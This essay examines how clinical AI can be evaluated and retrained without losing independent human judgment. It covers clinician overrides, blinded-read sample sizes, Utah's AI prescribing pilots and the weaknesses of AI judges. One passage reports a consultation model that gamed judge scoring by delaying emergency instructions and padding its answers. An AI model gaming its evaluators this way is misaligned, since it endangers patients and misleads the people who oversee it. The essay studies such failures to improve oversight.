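If departures contain information that an AI lacks, developers could train the AI on them. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI that recommends treatments for chronic diseases. Developers already improve chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and the paper similarly treats an override as a doctor's preference for her own plan over the AI's. Most earlier research on computer alerts instead treated overrides as failures. A systematic review cited in the paper found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts.

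They distinguish five reasons for an override:

- The clinician knows something about the patient that the AI doesn't.
- She has the same information but disagrees.
- She agrees but has no time or staff to act on the advice.
- A rule at her clinic forbids it.
- She lacks the skill or confidence to carry it out.

Only genuine disagreement should directly change the AI's estimate of which treatment is best. But clinicians don't usually record why they overrode the AI, so the system has to infer the reason from patterns in their behaviour.

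Misunderstanding why professionals depart from the AI could make it worse. Suppose the AI correctly recommends a heart drug, and 35 of 50 doctors decline because they have never started a patient on it. A simple learning system would treat their refusals as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. They also warn against taking acceptance at face value, because a system can learn almost nothing from the agreement of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought.

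Their solution is to give more weight to capable clinicians. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers her own plan is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much better her plan really is and β rises with her capability. If her plan is better by one unit, a clinician with a β of 3 will prefer it 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 only 62% of the time. The system can therefore learn a lot from an override by the first clinician and little from one by the second.

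The proposal assumes that developers can estimate each clinician's capability. Singh and colleagues would alternate between estimating capability and estimating the value of treatments, using each estimate to improve the other. This could become circular. If the system rates a clinician as less capable because she often rejects the treatment it ranks highest, it will discount her overrides in the cases where its ranking is wrong. To avoid that, the system needs evidence of her skill that doesn't depend on its own rankings, such as her patients' outcomes.

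It also assumes that the system can observe outcomes. This is plausible for chronic disease, where a clinic can check a patient's blood pressure after 30 days or whether she was admitted to hospital within 90. Singh and colleagues recognise, though, that it would be a mistake to credit the outcome to the treatment without further analysis. They are still testing their framework's predictions in a working clinical programme.

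Training on unsorted overrides would be risky when the AI is very accurate. In the worked example with the 99% accurate AI, the developer would collect 238 overrides from 10,000 cases, 198 of them wrong. Sorting overrides by the clinician's capability depends on clinicians differing in skill, and Singh and colleagues count that variation among the advantages of their data. If a generation of clinicians all learned their work from the same AI, the system would have less variation to learn from.

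## Whether blinded samples or AI judges can replace everyday independent practice

Even if models need independent human judgments, not every professional necessarily has to work without AI. Pollsters estimate how a country will vote from a few thousand interviews. A hospital could likewise have experts judge a small random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output.

### How many blinded reads a hospital needs

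A blinded read is an expert's judgment of a case, made while the AI's output is hidden. Suppose an AI is wrong in about 5% of cases, and a hospital wants to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If the hospital can tell for certain whether the AI was right in each sampled case, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 reads

Reading a sample of 1,825 studies isn't much work. The Northwestern archive grew by about 257,000 X-ray studies a year, so the sample is 0.7% of a year's total. Reports there took just over three minutes each without AI, so one radiologist could report the whole sample in about 95 hours.

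An average can hide a group of patients for whom the AI does much worse. If the group makes up 1% of patients, the hospital needs about 182,500 random reads to collect 1,825 from that group. Selecting those patients directly would take only 1,825 reads, although Northwestern would see only about 2,600 of them a year. Direct selection also works only for groups that a hospital can look up, such as children or people scanned on a particular machine, and not for patients whose hairline fractures nobody reported.

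The formula assumes a reliable reference, and a single blinded read isn't one. Suppose the radiologist is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the AI. The two then disagree in 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of cases, and a hospital that counted every disagreement as an AI error would report 14% instead of 5%. More reads would only make it more confident in the wrong figure. If it knew the radiologist's error rate, it could work back to the AI's:

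(0.14 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.05

But it would then need about 7,200 reads for the same precision. And if it assumed her error rate was 10% when the true rate was 9%, it would estimate the AI's error rate at 3.9%.

A better plan is to check the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree, about 255 in a sample of 1,825, by biopsy, follow-up, or a panel that doesn't know which answer was the AI's. This misses the nine or so cases in which both made the same mistake, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that auditors also review a random sample of the agreements.

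Experts may also read differently when they know they are being tested, as the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' mammography study seem to have done. A hospital can reduce this effect by mixing the sampled scans into the ordinary worklist and showing the AI's output as soon as the radiologist has recorded an answer, so that the patient still benefits from the AI.

A sample that is large enough to test a model is usually too small to retrain it. When experts copy the AI in 60% of cases, retraining corrects the missed fracture only if more than 26% of the labels for that fracture come from people who hadn't seen the AI's output. If only 1% do, the developer has to count each of those labels about 35 times. If one scan in 1,000 shows this fracture, a 1% sample of a year's scans at Northwestern would contain two or three examples. Somebody might notice the problem from these, but the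 hospital would have to find more before a model could learn to detect the fracture.

### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

In 2023 Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published a method called prediction-powered inference, which makes a small number of human labels go further. It takes the AI's labels for all the cases and uses the human labels to correct their average error:

estimate = average AI label on all cases + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample

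Suppose an AI reports fractures in 8% of 100,000 scans. Radiologists, blind to the AI's results, read a random 1,000 of those scans. They find fractures in 30 that the AI cleared and no fracture in 10 that it flagged. The net correction is 20 more scans with fractures per 1,000, which raises the estimate to 10%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. With the radiologists' 1,000 labels alone, the margin would be 1.9 points, and they would have to read about 2,200 scans to reduce it to 1.2.

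The AI doesn't need to be accurate, because a bad AI produces a larger correction and a wider margin. But the sample must be a random draw from the same patients, the AI must not have trained on it, and the human labels must be right. If the radiologists had seen the AI's answers and copied 80% of them, the correction would shrink from 20 per 1,000 to 4. The hospital would then get a less accurate estimate, 8.4%, with a misleadingly narrow margin of 0.6 points.

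The method is less useful for finding out how often the AI is wrong. The AI's own labels can't help, because the AI is always right when measured against them. The hospital needs a second system, such as an AI judge, that predicts which answers are wrong. If the judge catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly flags 2% of its correct answers, the 1,825 reads fall to about 1,500. If it flags 5% of answers at random, the number doubles from 1,825 to 3,650, although later versions of the method limit this increase by giving a poor judge less weight.

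### Holding some patients out of the model's reach

Blinded reads keep the AI from influencing a label that is somebody's opinion, but they don't help when the AI's advice has changed the outcome itself, as when doctors act on a correct warning and the patient survives. For such cases, statisticians have proposed randomly choosing a held-out group of patients whose doctors never see the model's predictions, then retraining the model only on data from those patients.

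In 2022 Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues worked out how large the group should be. If it is too small, the new model will be poor, and if it is too large, many patients go without a useful prediction. Suppose a programme serves a million patients, and each held-out patient has an extra 1% chance of harm. Suppose also that a model trained on n held-out patients causes avoidable harm to a share 4/n of everybody else. The expected number of people harmed is then roughly

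0.01n + 4,000,000/n

This is smallest, at about 400 people, when 20,000 patients are held out. It would be about 2,000 people if either 2,000 or 200,000 were held out. If the programme served four times as many patients, the best size for the held-out group would only double, so a national programme can hold out a smaller share of its patients than a single hospital can. For a real score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommended holding out around 10,000 people.

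If the harms can be quantified, this partly answers Froomkin and colleagues' worry that nobody could say how large a control group should be, but it doesn't answer their ethical objection. It also assumes that doctors treat held-out patients as they would if the model had never existed. A doctor who has learned from the model which signs to worry about will probably act on them for held-out patients too.

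In diagnosis, the ethical problem of withholding the AI from patients is mostly avoidable, because the radiologist can look at the AI's answer after recording her own. Programmes need to withhold the AI only where acting on its advice would change the outcome they want to learn from.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is letting several companies' AI systems write or renew prescriptions, with less human review over time. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

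The physicians apparently see the AI's choice first. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that they review the AI's recommendation, and neither account mentions a physician choosing a treatment before seeing it. Their approvals are therefore AI-shaped labels. Nolla also told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. The recommendations may have been good, since mild acne is fairly easy to treat. But if those clinicians also saw the recommendations first, the figure is hard to interpret, because an AI that was right 90% of the time got 96.4% agreement in the earlier copying example.

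The first stage is also short. If the AI makes a certain mistake with one patient in 200, there is a 61% chance that the mistake won't occur among the first 100.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a clinical AI must normally agree with its clinician reviewers at a set rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. For Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Monitoring then moves to random monthly samples.

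Those figures are demanding, and an AI could be more likely to meet them if physicians copy its answers. Suppose the AI is perfect, and physicians who judge for themselves get 3% of requests wrong. The AI can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests to pass the first stage, so it would have only about a 13% chance of passing. If the physicians copied it in two cases out of three, the chance would rise to 89%. An agreement threshold set above the physicians' own accuracy is very hard to pass when they judge independently, unless somebody adjudicates the disagreements.

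Figures from another refill pilot, run by the company Doctronic, suggest that physicians' errors matter here. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026), physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review, so the second physician seems to have sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputes. That is reassuring about the AI if the second physician didn't know the AI's answers, but the article doesn't specify whether this was the case.

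Utah could get much better evidence from the same physicians at little extra cost. Nolla's AI can only choose from a list of preapproved treatments, so a reviewing physician could look at the patient's photographs and medical details and pick from the same list before seeing the AI's choice. The state could require this for the weekly samples too, and for the Doctronic renewals that physicians check at random. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, they will check roughly 10% of renewals after the first 250 in each drug class. The terms of the prescribing pilots can still change, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that the state's medical board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise them.

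### Who would do the blinded reading

A blinded sample of 1,825 reads a year may be large enough statistically, but it won't keep anyone in practice. Britain's breast-screening programme expects each reader to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year. If a hospital divided its blinded sample among 20 radiologists who otherwise always used AI, each would do about 90 unaided reads a year. Even a radiologist who read the whole sample would fall well short of 5,000. The amount of unaided work a hospital needs may therefore depend less on the sample-size formula than on how quickly people lose the skill.

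Froomkin and colleagues point out that doctors become good at labelling scans by treating patients. Hospitals therefore currently get the ability to produce training data almost for free, as a by-product of ordinary practice. Economists call this a positive externality, because others benefit from it without paying for it. When an AI takes over diagnosis, doctors lose the practice that gives them this skill.

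The natural reply is that companies will pay for experts once experts become scarce. Froomkin and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they think anyone relying on it has to believe four things, which they list from most to least plausible:

- AI companies will earn enough to keep many doctors on staff, although years may pass between the new scanners that require new labels.
- The companies will find some way to train these doctors other than having them diagnose patients, such as diagnosing alongside the machine and comparing answers.
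- Doctors will find this work fulfilling enough to prefer it to treating people.
- Those doctors will be as good as the ones who supply labels now.

The first condition looks more plausible than it did in 2019, because AI developers now buy expert judgment on a large scale. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to build HealthBench. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI spent several hundred hours interviewing people such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders about how they judge AI answers.

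But these companies are buying skills that people acquired elsewhere, mostly before AI was good at the work. The trade shows that developers will pay for the by-product while it exists, but not that they would pay to train a radiologist for a decade, particularly if a competitor could then hire her away. It therefore provides little evidence about the other three conditions.

Buyers also can't be sure that they are getting human judgment, since a radiologist working at home could use other AI tools even if the hospital hides its own. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the finished text that 33–46% of them had used a chatbot. In a follow-up, about 30% did so, and the researchers roughly halved this by asking workers not to and by adding obstacles such as disabling copy and paste. These were low-paid workers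 writing text, so the rate among specialists reading scans may be much lower, but chatbots have also become far more useful since.

#### A tax and a corps of experts

The government could pay for the skill if the market won't. Froomkin and colleagues consider a tax on medical AI, or a subsidy for employing doctors, that would reflect the value of the lost by-product. They dislike the tax on its own because it would raise patients' costs, and if it discouraged hospitals from using the AI, some patients would miss a better diagnosis. They are more interested in spending the money on a corps of expert radiologists, perhaps at the National Institutes of Health or among teaching hospitals. The corps would monitor the AI's accuracy, label new data when needed, do research and respond to medical emergencies.

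They worry that nobody would know how big to make the corps, since there would be almost no market prices to guide the decision. The sample-size formula gives a rough minimum. Suppose the corps tests AI on 200 kinds of finding or patient, with 1,825 X-rays for each kind and three blinded readers per X-ray. At just over three minutes a read, the work would take about 57,000 hours, or a little over 30 radiologists working full time for a year. The corps could use the same labels to test every competing product, as long as developers never got access to them.

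CT and MRI scans take longer to read, and the corps would have other duties, so the real number would be several times larger, though still a small fraction of the profession. Recruitment is the harder problem, because thirty people can't train their own successors if no other hospital teaches unaided reading, and new members would need years of practice on real patients before their labels were useful. Froomkin and colleagues would also like them to have advanced training in machine learning, which would further reduce the number of candidates.

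### What AI judges miss

Developers would need far fewer experts if AI could do the checking. They have a strong reason to try, because AI now writes more than clinicians can read. One vendor's system drafts notes for over a million medical encounters a week. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reviews how well AI judges do this kind of checking, and several of the results are poor.

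In an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, AI judges broadly agreed with physicians when rating answers on a graded safety scale. But when the judges were asked only to pass or fail the answers, they passed 89–100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe. A developer who looked only at the graded ratings might have thought the judges were ready to use.

Overall agreement can hide such failures when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose an AI judge reviews 100 notes, misses five that clinicians consider unsafe, and flags five that they consider safe. It agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 90% of those, but if only five are unsafe, it catches none.

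AI judges are especially poor at detecting omissions. In one study of eight judge designs, the judges could hardly tell a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, although they detected added or altered facts well. A judge may well pass an AI scribe's note that leaves out the instruction to go to the emergency department if the patient's chest pain returns. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't solve this. They improved somewhat only when they had to check each fact in the conversation against the note.

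People, much like AI judges, are weak at catching omissions, as Taib and colleagues found with cancers that the AI had missed. If a hospital has doctors skim AI-written notes and an AI judge score them, neither check will therefore make up for the other's weakness.

#### Panels of judges

Using several AI judges helps most when their errors are independent. If three judges each pass 89% of unsafe answers and their errors are independent, at least one will flag about 30% of those answers, compared with 11% for a single judge. But judges built on different companies' models can share errors, in which case the extra two add little. In the evaluation of advice on children's care, the judges' ratings agreed more with one another than with physicians' ratings, and panels of judges came no closer to the physicians' ratings than the best single judge did.

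Agreement among AI judges can still help a developer choose which ones to investigate further. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges on feedback that an AI coach had written for dental hygiene students. They found that one judge reported invented facts that none of the others had noticed, and that some of the coach's answers had been cut short. Their procedure uses experts' time only for judges that pass such checks. But they stress that judges can agree and all be wrong, and that only experts who grade without seeing the judges' scores can show whether a judge is accurate. They have not yet had experts do this grading.

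#### When developers train on the judge's scores

The risk grows when developers use a judge to choose between models or to train one, because this rewards models for answers that the judge mistakenly scores too highly. In a study of AI medical consultations, the model earned points for each criterion it met. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as telling the patient to call emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before training, as measured by physicians' criteria not used in the training.

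This can happen without retraining. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from a different model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that picked the prompt with the best safety score could have ended up with a model much worse at diagnosis. Clarke and Dietz found a similar problem with search engines.

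*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends that developers run the final test on sealed cases that nobody used in development, comparing the new system with the one it would replace. The assessors should be people who didn't help build the AI judge and who know neither its scores nor which system wrote which answer. Once developers make changes in response to the results, the cases no longer count as sealed. To validate the judge, several clinicians should rate the same answers without seeing its scores or one another's.

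Validating an AI judge still requires blinded samples of human judgment, so a judge reduces the number of human judgments a hospital needs without removing the need for them. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts.

The evidence against AI judges is recent. Of the paper's 66 references, 19 are preprints, including most of those on judges' shared errors and on models that learn to exploit a judge's criteria. Results also depend heavily on how people set up the judge. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A better-designed judge might therefore avoid some of these failures, but people would need independent labels to know which instructions were right.

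### Judges that experts have calibrated

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that a well-built AI judge can stand in for experts. They work with Forum AI, which builds such judges, and they tested theirs on AI answers about the news. They first interviewed senior experts about how they assessed particular answers and turned this reasoning into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards to a set of answers without seeing one another's labels. The developers adjusted the judge until it reproduced the experts' results, then tested it on answers they had held back.

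In one task, two experts and the judge sorted the sources cited in an answer into six types, such as scholarly or commercial. The experts agreed with an alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.81 against the experts' agreed labels on a different measure, F1, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of the experts' labels it reproduced. On whether an answer was politically neutral, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the judge's F1 was 0.86.

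These results are good, but they don't quite show that the judge matches an expert. Alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't, so an F1 of 0.86 isn't necessarily better than an alpha of 0.72. The judge also did less well at scoring the overall quality of an answer's sources, where its correlation with the experts was only 0.37.

The experts' contribution seems to matter a great deal. Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI coding agents devise their own standards from a short description of the task. The calibrated judge's agreement with experts in spotting bad sources was 0.79, where 0 is chance, while the agents' judges scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents had to guess what the experts would count as bad, though a developer who skipped the experts would have to guess too.

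If this approach works in medicine, a few dozen experts could do the checking that now takes thousands, which would seriously weaken the claim that everyone has to keep practising. But medicine would still need a source of those experts. Goldfarb and colleagues say that each new field needs its own experts and standards, and they plan to keep replacing about a third of their test questions as the subject changes. They also concede that a different panel of equally qualified people might have set different standards. A calibrated judge learns its experts' blind spots along with their skill, so if those experts had learned their judgment from an AI, the judge would reproduce that AI's errors.

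### Answers that a rule can check

Some work can be checked without a human or AI judge. Froomkin and colleagues note that machines can retrain without people on games like Go and on physical tasks with measurable results, such as picking up an object. Mathematics is an even clearer case because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it or whether any mathematician could have found it. Losing unaided experts does little damage to ground truth in such fields, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

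A software program either passes its tests or fails them, but if the same AI wrote the program and the tests, both may rest on the same misunderstanding of what the customer wanted.

Some parts of medical work are checkable too, and developers can look for more. A simple program can confirm that a prescribed dose is right for the patient's weight, or that an AI agent has entered an order in the correct record. Breaking a vague question into such parts can help even when a model still has to check them, as it did when judges compared a clinical note with the conversation one fact at a time. But checking the dose doesn't show whether the patient needed the drug.
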